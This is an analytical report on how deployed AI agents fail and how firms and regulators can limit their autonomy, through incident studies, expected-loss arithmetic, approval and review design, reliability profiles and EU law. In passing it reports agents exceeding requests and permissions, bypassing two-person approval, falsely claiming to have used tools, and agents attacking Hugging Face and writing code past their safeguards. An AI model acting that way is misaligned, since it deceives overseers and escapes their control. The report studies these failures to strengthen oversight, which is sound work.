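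Missing or unusable records of what happened, such as the consumer lender's logs, are common to every kind of system. Some errors are never logged because nothing flags them as errors. Wang and colleagues describe an agent from the software company Lovable that wrote an access check backwards, so it blocked authorized users and admitted unauthorized ones. More than 170 apps went live with the flaw, and one exposed 18,697 user records.

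### Failure to tell the regulator

Only the Cruise case clearly shows incomplete reporting to a regulator, and people were responsible for it, not the AI. NHTSA learned that the company's reports had left out the dragging of a pedestrian when it watched video it had requested from Cruise. Regulators should therefore ask for recordings and logs from the start instead of relying on a company's summary.

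Knight's failure moved share prices across the market, so the company could hardly have hidden it. Waymo filed recalls for its school bus fault, and Utah found Doctronic's first two monthly reports substantially compliant with the agreement. A company can also fail to report a harm because it never heard of it, which is a greater concern with prescriptions and diagnosis than with car crashes.

### Twelve failure modes in 695 incidents

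Wang and colleagues studied the same problem from the user's side, asking what people could see, stop or undo when a system failed. They started with 3,754 records in two public collections, the AIAAIC repository and the AI Incident Database. After searching by product name, tag and title and removing duplicates, they had 950 candidates. They kept 695 in which a deployed system had failed someone who used or encountered it.

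Two researchers wrote short descriptions of what had gone wrong in 200 incidents and grouped similar descriptions. The team then revised the groups over more than sixteen rounds, ending with 12 failure modes across three stages. One incident can appear under several modes. An incident counts as low autonomy if the user took part in each step, and as high autonomy if the system worked alone between contacts with the user.

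| Stage | Failure mode | Low autonomy | High autonomy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| During interaction | Unclear whether the user is dealing with an AI, or in what role | 63 | 25 |
| | Unclear where information came from | 184 | 40 |
| | User cannot see what the agent is doing | 19 | 19 |
| | User cannot easily pause or limit it | 45 | 36 |
| | Agent goes beyond the request | 170 | 91 |
| When wrong | Nobody notices the error in time | 114 | 38 |
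| | Error is visible, but too late to stop | 6 | 54 |
| | Attempt to stop or take over fails | 25 | 17 |
| | No effective way to repair the harm | 22 | 20 |
| Over time | Behaviour drifts from its intended role | 43 | 13 |
| | Old permissions extend to new activities | 16 | 28 |
| | User becomes unhealthily dependent | 49 | 5 |

The labels are fairly reliable. The two researchers separately coded 139 incidents, and their agreement beyond chance was 0.95 for autonomy and between 0.74 and 0.93 for the failure modes, where 1 is perfect.

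Every failure mode appeared at both levels of autonomy, but often in a different form. At low autonomy, the typical failure is a wrong answer that a person can still reject, while at high autonomy it is an action that has already happened. If Operator had only been able to report prices, it would have given the journalist a list of them instead of buying the eggs.

Wang and colleagues conclude that lowering autonomy changes how a system fails rather than whether it fails. Their data support only the weaker claim that each failure mode can occur at either level of autonomy. Nobody knows how much people used the systems behind these counts, so less autonomy might still make some failures far rarer.

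The comparison also can't show whether approval helps, because agents that ask for approval before acting count as high autonomy. Many of the low-autonomy incidents involve companion chatbots or voice assistants, which have little in common with a payment agent. Most of the high-autonomy incidents are also more recent, so the comparison is partly between older and newer technology. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that they derived the failure modes from a collection with more low-autonomy cases (453) than others (242).

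The searches also missed some incidents. When the researchers checked 280 of the records their searches had passed over, 23 belonged in the study. At that rate, they missed about 230 incidents, or a quarter of the total. All 23 fit the existing failure modes, so the list of modes is more reliable than the counts.

Some of the examples are also out of date or disputed. The paper cites PocketOS as a case of lost backups, but the host later recovered the data. It states as fact that Amazon's Kiro agent inherited an engineer's access, bypassed a rule requiring two people to approve changes and caused an outage, though Amazon blames user error.

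### A test of 10,000 agent turns

Bousetouane (2026), in *Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith*, tested agents on invented tasks in finance and health care. The test had 1,000 conversations with a total of 10,000 turns, each turn being one step in a conversation with the agent. He counted defects in 4,179 turns, or about 42%.

The paper defines a defect loosely, as a failure relevant to deployment, and assigns each faulty turn one main type. Safety failures, tool misuse and unsupported claims each made up about a third of the defects. In another 99 turns, the agent claimed to have used a tool when it had not, the same kind of false account that Replit's agent gave.

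A small language model judged each case by playing three reviewers who debated until they reached a verdict, and a larger model served as a backup. The paper doesn't report how often the backup was used, nor does it compare the verdicts with those of human experts. Bousetouane works for ProofAgent.ai and used its testing tool, so he has an interest in showing that companies need such tests.

The 42% comes from a test made up of traps designed to make agents fail, with no real patients or customers involved. It does not measure harm or the rate of errors in normal use. Bousetouane himself warns against reading it as a production failure rate.

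It is also an average over a mix of agents he chose. Half of the turns used a deliberately poor set-up, with weak instructions, vague tool descriptions and few guardrails. A third used a small 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and even the strongest model used, Llama 4 Maverick, is far behind the best models of late 2026.

| Model | Defects with the poor set-up | Defects with the better set-up |
| --- | --- | --- |
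| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 98.4% | 52.1% |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion parameters | 49.8% | 0.5% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 49.0% | 0.8% |

A bank that used either of the larger models with the better set-up would get a figure of about 0.7%, not 42%. The set-up mattered far more than the choice between those two models. But the better set-up improved the instructions, tools and guardrails at the same time, so the test can't show which change helped most.

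Estimating a rate of harm from a defect rate requires knowing how often real turns resemble a trap and how often a defect gets past the bank's other controls and hurts someone. If these rates were one in 1,000 and one in ten, a 42% defect rate would mean 42 harmful turns per million, and a 0.7% defect rate would mean fewer than one. Both assumed rates are invented, and the true values could easily differ by a factor of 100.

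### Where the sectors differ

The same failure can have very different consequences in different sectors.

| Setting | Can someone undo it? | How fast is the harm? | Who suffers? | Who must report it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share trading | Rarely | Seconds to minutes | The firm and other investors | The SEC can demand the firm's records |
| Payments by a customer's agent | Sometimes | Seconds | Usually the customer | The customer has to notice and complain |
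| Lending decisions | Often, if someone notices | Days to months | The applicant | In the EU, the system's provider, for serious incidents from December 2027 |
| Prescription renewal in Utah | Until the patient takes the drug | Days to months | The patient | Doctronic, to the state |
| Medical devices | Rarely, after an injury | Seconds in surgery, years for a missed eye disease | The patient | Manufacturers and hospitals, to the FDA |
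| Driverless cars | Not after a serious injury | Seconds | Passengers and other road users | The operator, to NHTSA, but only for crashes |

Whether an agent's mistake can be reversed depends more on the particular action than on the sector. Knight could not reverse most of its trades, while a pharmacist can cancel a mistaken renewal before the patient collects it. In *Trustworthy Agentic AI*, Syed, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) place health care in their highest risk tier because they regard its harms as irreversible, and the management of financial accounts one tier lower because they regard its losses as recoverable. This ranking is their own judgement and is reasonable as a first approximation.

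It also matters whether a firm suffers from its system's mistakes. Knight bore most of its own loss, but a lender loses little when its agent wrongly refuses a good applicant. Lending therefore needs outside checks more than trading does, even though its failures are slower and less dramatic.

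## How limits on an agent's autonomy are chosen

Whether an agent should act alone depends on the action, because the same agent may draft letters, which are easy to correct, and send payments that cannot be reversed. For each action, a firm or regulator can compare the likely losses with and without human review, and set a hard limit where one mistake could be ruinous. These estimates will be rough because few firms know how often their agents fail or how many failures their reviewers catch. People also disagree about the standard an agent should meet, and some argue that nobody should build fully autonomous agents.

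### Three parts of the expected loss

The expected loss is the average loss per decision over many decisions. Srivastava and Sah split it into three factors:

expected loss = P(F) × P(H | F, A) × E[S | H]

P(F) is the chance that the system fails, for example by choosing the wrong account. P(H | F, A) is the chance that a failure causes harm at automation level A. E[S | H] is the average size of the harm when harm occurs.

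A better model makes faulty decisions less often, an approval step makes a faulty decision less likely to cause harm, and a cap on the value of each payment limits the size of the harm. Autonomy mainly affects the second factor, the chance that a faulty decision causes harm. If every faulty decision that takes effect does harm, this chance equals the share of faulty decisions that get past the checks, which a firm can measure by feeding known errors into them.

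Srivastava and Sah score automation from 0 to 1 on three questions: who makes the decision, how hard it is to override, and how slowly people detect a failure. They use the highest of the three as the overall score. An agent that needs approval for every action would therefore still rate as highly automated if people took a month to notice its mistakes.

The formula relies on two doubtful assumptions. It treats the failure rate as independent of the automation level, but a firm may test an agent less carefully if it expects a reviewer to catch the mistakes. It also assumes that harm requires a failure, which leaves out cases where a patient runs out of medicine while a correct renewal waits for approval. Srivastava and Sah add the cost of oversight separately, and the best automation level is the one with the lowest total cost.

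Their example is a lender that handles 1,000 applications a month, with a 3% failure rate and an average harm of $50,000 per failure. If 85% of failures take effect, the lender loses $1,275,000 a month. Human review that lets through only 15% of failures cuts this to $225,000, so it is easily worth its $100,000 cost. The numbers are invented, and the result depends heavily on reviewers catching 85% of failures. If they caught only 20%, the review would save $75,000, which is less than it costs.

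### A worked example with a payments agent

The numbers in this example are also invented. An agent pays 10,000 supplier invoices a month and makes a mistake on one in 500, or 20 a month. Each mistake that goes through costs the firm an average of $2,000 after recoveries. Reviewers catch 70% of the mistakes they see. Each review costs $3 in staff time and $1 in late fees and lost early-payment discounts caused by the delay.

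| Policy | Mistakes that go through | Loss from mistakes | Staff time | Delay | Total per month |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No review | 20 | $40,000 | $0 | $0 | $40,000 |
| Review a random 10% | 18.6 | $37,200 | $3,000 | $1,000 | $41,200 |
| Review the largest 10% | 18.6 | $23,200 | $3,000 | $1,000 | $27,200 |
| Review every payment | 6 | $12,000 | $30,000 | $10,000 | $52,000 |

With no review, the expected loss per payment is 1/500 × 1 × $2,000, or $4. Full review reduces this to 0.3 × $4, or $1.20. The firm would spend $4 per payment on review to save $2.80. Full review would pay for itself only if the agent made more than one mistake in 350 payments, or if the average mistake cost more than about $2,860.

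Reviewing the largest payments works best here because the example assumes that they account for 60% of the losses. As many mistakes get through as with a random sample, but they are smaller. The random sample is still useful for learning how often the agent fails across all its work, but this is slow because the 1,000 payments reviewed each month would contain only about two mistakes.

The reviewers' catch rate matters as much as the agent's error rate. If people reviewing 10,000 payments a month caught only 14% of mistakes, about the rate at which Anthropic's paid testers blocked dangerous commands, full review would cost about $74,000 in total, almost twice as much as no review.

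Delay can matter even more for a prescription agent. Suppose the agent makes a dangerous error in one renewal out of 2,000 and doctors who review its renewals catch 70% of these errors, but one patient in 1,000 comes to serious harm while waiting for approval. Over 100,000 renewals, the review would prevent 35 cases of harm and cause 100. The clinic should try to speed up the review before considering whether to drop it.

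Average losses can also obscure the risk of a rare but disastrous error. A one-in-100-million chance of sending $50 million to a stranger adds only 50 cents to the expected loss per payment, but that one payment could bankrupt a small firm. A cap on payment size easily removes this risk, and nobody has to estimate its probability. Regulators should also count losses to other people, such as loan applicants whom an agent wrongly refuses.

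### The limits a firm can set

The table applies the main kinds of limit to the same payments agent.

| Limit | Example | What it can miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Permitted actions | The agent can pay existing suppliers but has no tool for adding one | A second payment of the same invoice |
| Value and volume caps | $50,000 per payment, $2 million per day and 100 payments per hour | Mistakes below the caps |
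| Time limits | The agent's credentials expire after each batch | A single fast mistake |
| Approval for irreversible steps | A person confirms the first payment to any new account number | Errors the reviewer overlooks |
| Staged release | The agent starts with small invoices, and the cap rises if it meets a set standard | Rare errors |
| A tested means of stopping | Staff can revoke the agent's credentials and regularly practise doing so | Harm that happens before anyone notices |

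These limits work best when software outside the agent enforces them. Knight Capital lacked pre-trade limits of this kind. Removing a tool is safer than telling the agent not to use it, as the Replit code freeze showed.

An approval step can fail in at least four ways, according to Wang and colleagues. The agent might skip it, or nobody might have added one for the operation that matters. The agent might inherit the authority of the person who was supposed to approve its work, or the reviewer might approve everything. A firm can find the first three problems by testing its software, but it has to test its reviewers to find the fourth.

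Sometimes a firm can make an action reversible instead of requiring approval for it. A one-hour hold on payments gives staff time to cancel a mistake and does little harm if the invoice is not urgent. The firm has to build this in beforehand, because an action may destroy the information needed to undo it. Wang and colleagues describe an agent that removed a stranger from a waiting list while exploring a booking system, then reported that it could not restore the person's place.

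Limits can also depend on the agent's behaviour. When an automated check blocks Anthropic's coding agent three times in a row, or 20 times in a session, the agent goes back to asking for manual approval. A bank could suspend an agent that repeatedly tried to exceed its daily cap, even if every attempt failed.

In a staged release, a firm should decide in advance what threshold the agent must meet before its cap is raised. Suppose the firm requires 95% confidence that serious errors occur in fewer than one payment in 1,000. By the rule of three, the agent must complete about 3,000 payments without a serious error. If one occurs, the agent must complete about 4,700 payments in total without a second. Utah's trial reduces doctors' review in phases but has no such numerical standard. The firm should also decide in advance when to lower the cap again, for instance after the supplier changes the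 model.

A stop control must work while the agent is busy. Wang and colleagues cite an Australian telecommunications company whose software kept sending technicians on unnecessary visits while staff tried to stop it. Revoking credentials is more reliable than sending the agent a message because it doesn't depend on the agent's cooperation. Staff also need a plan for unfinished work, since stopping a payroll run halfway leaves half the employees unpaid.

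### Reliability profiles for agents in finance

Banks describe their agents' limits in different ways, which makes the agents hard to compare. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard document for each agent that a financial firm deploys. Mike Hsu is a former acting head of the OCC. The proposal, sponsored by the non-profit MLCommons, is still a working draft.

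A profile is a claim that the agent works reliably within a boundary, and it is specific enough for a test to disprove. The boundary has four parts, which the table applies to the draft's example of an agent that handles payment exceptions (payments that did not go through normally).

| Part of the boundary | What it covers | The payment-exceptions agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Autonomy tier | How much the agent does alone and who takes over if it cannot continue | A person approves every material action |
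| Operating domain | The task, data, customers and jurisdiction | Payment exceptions at one bank |
| Action classes | What the agent may and may not do | It may read, analyse, draft and write internal notes, but may not move funds or contact customers |
| Control envelope | The safeguards around the agent | Software blocks and logs any attempt to move funds |

The five autonomy tiers run from T0, where the agent only reads or suggests, to T4, where it acts without approval inside limits that software enforces. An agent that needs a person's approval for each material action belongs in T2, but only if the approval logs show real review. If reviewers approve everything by reflex, the agent belongs in T3, the tier for agents that handle a whole task and ask for help when unsure.

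The best idea in Hsu and colleagues' proposal is to classify an agent by what its reviewers do rather than by what the bank's policy requires. They would measure how long reviewers take and how often reviewers edit or reject the agent's work. They would also insert harmless mistakes, block them before they take effect and count how many the reviewers catch.

The draft ranks 12 types of action, mainly from easiest to hardest to undo. Reading data is first, and moving funds, changing access rights and creating other agents are near the end. By this ranking, an agent that only reads data, even entirely on its own, is less risky than an assistant that prepares a wire transfer for one-click approval. The ranking does not cover data theft, so a bank would have to assess that risk separately.

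Evidence for a profile has three levels. At the first, the bank compiles the profile from its own documents and settings. At the second, the bank tests the agent in its own environment. At the third, a qualified outside assessor runs the tests. The profile's overall level is the lowest level among its four parts, so excellent evidence about permissions can't make up for weak evidence about human approval. Failing a required safety condition also blocks the profile, however good the agent's average performance is.

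A profile lasts for a limited time, one month in both of the draft's detailed examples, and a major change can end it sooner. This suits agents because a new model or a wider permission can make last month's tests irrelevant. But monthly renewal would be a heavy burden for a bank with hundreds of agents. BNY, a US bank, reports that 20,000 employees are building agents on its internal platform. For such cases, the draft proposes a separate profile for the platform that limits what any agent built on it can do. If an agent breaches those limits, every profile that relies on the platform becomes void.

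Singapore's central bank published a related framework in July 2026, according to Hsu and colleagues. It checks an agent's identity, authority and limits before each action takes effect. The two proposals fit together well because a profile describes the limits to outsiders and these checks enforce them.

Nobody has shown that profiles predict which agents will cause harm, and Hsu and colleagues list this as an open question. The first two levels also rely on banks to assess themselves, and banks have an incentive to choose a favourable description. But banks can list each agent's prohibited actions or test their reviewers with deliberate mistakes before a standard is finished.

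### Four approaches in law

Regulators have several ways to decide what an agent may do, and they can combine them.

| Approach | Example | When it works best | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tiers based on consequences | The OCC's framework for bank examiners | Firms use agents for many different tasks | The firm may underestimate its own risk |
| Approval before use | FDA authorisation of IDx-DR | The system has one narrow task and rarely changes | An update can make the original tests irrelevant |
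| Regulatory sandbox | Utah's prescription trial | Existing rules prevent anyone from collecting evidence | Small trials can miss rare harms |
| A duty of human oversight | Article 14 of the EU's AI Act | People can understand and correct the system's output | A person may be present but not really checking |

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design high-risk AI systems, such as those that assess people's creditworthiness, so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The oversight must match the system's risks, level of autonomy and context.

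The people in charge must be able to understand the system's limitations, monitor it and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse its output, and to stop it in a safe state. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) explains that this duty supplements good system design by addressing the risks that remain after the Act's other requirements, including those on accuracy and cybersecurity, have been met.

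Article 14 of the EU AI Act does not generally require a person to approve each decision. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd, where two competent people must confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Some police and border uses are exempt from this rule.

The duty is therefore flexible but vague. One lender might have staff approve every refusal, while another checks a monthly sample, and both could argue that their oversight matches the risk. Hsu and colleagues note that the Act requires oversight without defining a scale of autonomy. The Act also requires that overseers be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, but this is a weak safeguard, because training did not remove the bias among the doctors in Pakistan. A regulator could learn more by asking how many planted mistakes a lender's reviewers had caught.

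No firm has to meet this duty yet. Like the Act's other high-risk rules, it takes effect on 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit assessment and on 2 August 2028 for regulated products. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the postponement to delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities. The exemption for older systems is temporary for those intended for public authorities, which must comply by 2 August 2030.

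### Should anyone build fully autonomous agents?

In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) argue that people should always keep some control over AI agents. The researchers worked at Hugging Face, which OpenAI's experimental agents attacked 17 months later.

"Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed" defines a fully autonomous agent as one that can write and run its own code "beyond predefined constraints". At the four lower levels of the paper's scale, developers decide which functions exist, even if the model chooses when and how to use them. An agent that can write any code can create functions that nobody considered, including some that bypass its safeguards.

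This definition is much narrower than the everyday meaning. Waymo's cars and IDx-DR act without a person's approval, but they do not write new programs to get around their limits, so the argument probably doesn't apply to them. Coding agents are harder to classify. The paper's table of levels describes the top level simply as a model that creates and runs new code, which would include most coding agents, but the main text seems to allow a coding agent that stays inside a closed test environment.

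Mitchell and colleagues collected descriptions of agents from products, surveys and news reports, and considered how more autonomy would affect 14 values. They expect risks to privacy, safety and security to rise with autonomy. They see both greater benefits and greater risks for efficiency and assistance. They also describe a false alarm in 1980, when computers showed more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America and people discovered the error by checking other warning systems.

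"Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed" concludes that full autonomy has "no clear benefit" and favors semi-autonomous systems. The claim of no clear benefit is too strong, since the paper's own analysis lists benefits that grow with autonomy. The paper also acknowledges the opposing view that highly autonomous AI could compensate for human errors and help with problems such as hunger and climate change, but it argues that even very advanced AI should remain under some human control.

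The paper's case is strongest where one failure could be catastrophic, because no number of successful tasks would make up for it. The attack on Hugging Face also showed that an agent able to write code can get past constraints its developers thought were adequate. But the paper contains no measurements of harm. To support a general ban, researchers would have to give similar agents the same tasks, with and without the freedom to write and run their own code, and show that this freedom causes serious failures that better containment can't prevent. Supporters of full autonomy would need to show that it brings benefits a restricted agent can't provide, and that containment works even when an agent tries to get around it.

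### Human performance as the benchmark

Another view is that an agent should be allowed to act alone once it does a task more safely than people do. Waymo's crash record is the best example of an agent meeting this standard. On this view, requiring perfection would keep people in a more dangerous system, just as banning safer cars would lead to more injuries.

Anthropic used this standard when it made an automated check the default for many users of its coding agent. In its experiment with paid testers, the check was far better than them at blocking dangerous commands. The testers stopped only six commands that the check had missed, so using both would have raised the share blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%.

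Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of sessions with the automated check. This evidence is less convincing than the experiment, because users were not assigned to the two groups at random and an AI model graded the harm. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

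Whether an agent does better than a human also depends on which human it is compared with. It might do better than a tired clerk with hundreds of payments to clear, but not a specialist who sees ten a day. An agent that does better on average can still be more dangerous in some situations, or make the same mistake in thousands of places at once, as Waymo's cars did around school buses.

A fair test would give people and agents comparable cases, count how many each handled and measure the results. It would report the worst errors separately and include the harm from wrongly refusing safe actions. Few banks or hospitals could supply such data now, because they seldom record their staff's error rates in enough detail.

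### When human review is a formality

A third position is that human review often provides much less safety than it appears to. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, studied 400 people who repeatedly reviewed software changes proposed by AI agents. Across 11,429 reviews over about seven months, the approval rate rose from 30.1% in each person's earlier reviews to 36.8% in the later ones, while requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. Comments on specific lines of code fell by 22% between the first and last tenths of people's reviews.

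Approval of code written by humans fell over the same period, so reviewers were not becoming more lenient overall. But Yu and colleagues did not directly measure the quality of the agents' code. All four main agents received updates during 2025, and if their code improved, reviewers would have had good reason to approve more of it and comment less.

The change was also modest. About 52% of reviewers became more approving, but 28% became less approving, and even in the later period most reviews did not end in approval. The median time for a review to arrive also rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5, probably because requests waited in a queue. A follow-up, *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026), suggests that the shift may be too small to show up in the wording of reviewers' comments.

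The study therefore suggests that review may weaken with experience, but it does not show that reviewers were approving bad code. Testing for that would require inserting known mistakes into real work. If a bank inserted 50 and its reviewers caught 35, their true catch rate would probably be between 56% and 81%. Repeating the test every few months would show whether they were becoming less careful. Hsu and colleagues recommend protections for staff. These matter because reviewers who fear punishment may start rejecting good work to be safe.

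A low catch rate would not by itself justify letting the agent act alone. The bank could first send reviewers fewer requests, show them the full consequences of each action or add an automated check. If reviewers still caught very little, the bank should stop treating their approval as a safeguard and tighten the agent's permissions or lower its spending cap.
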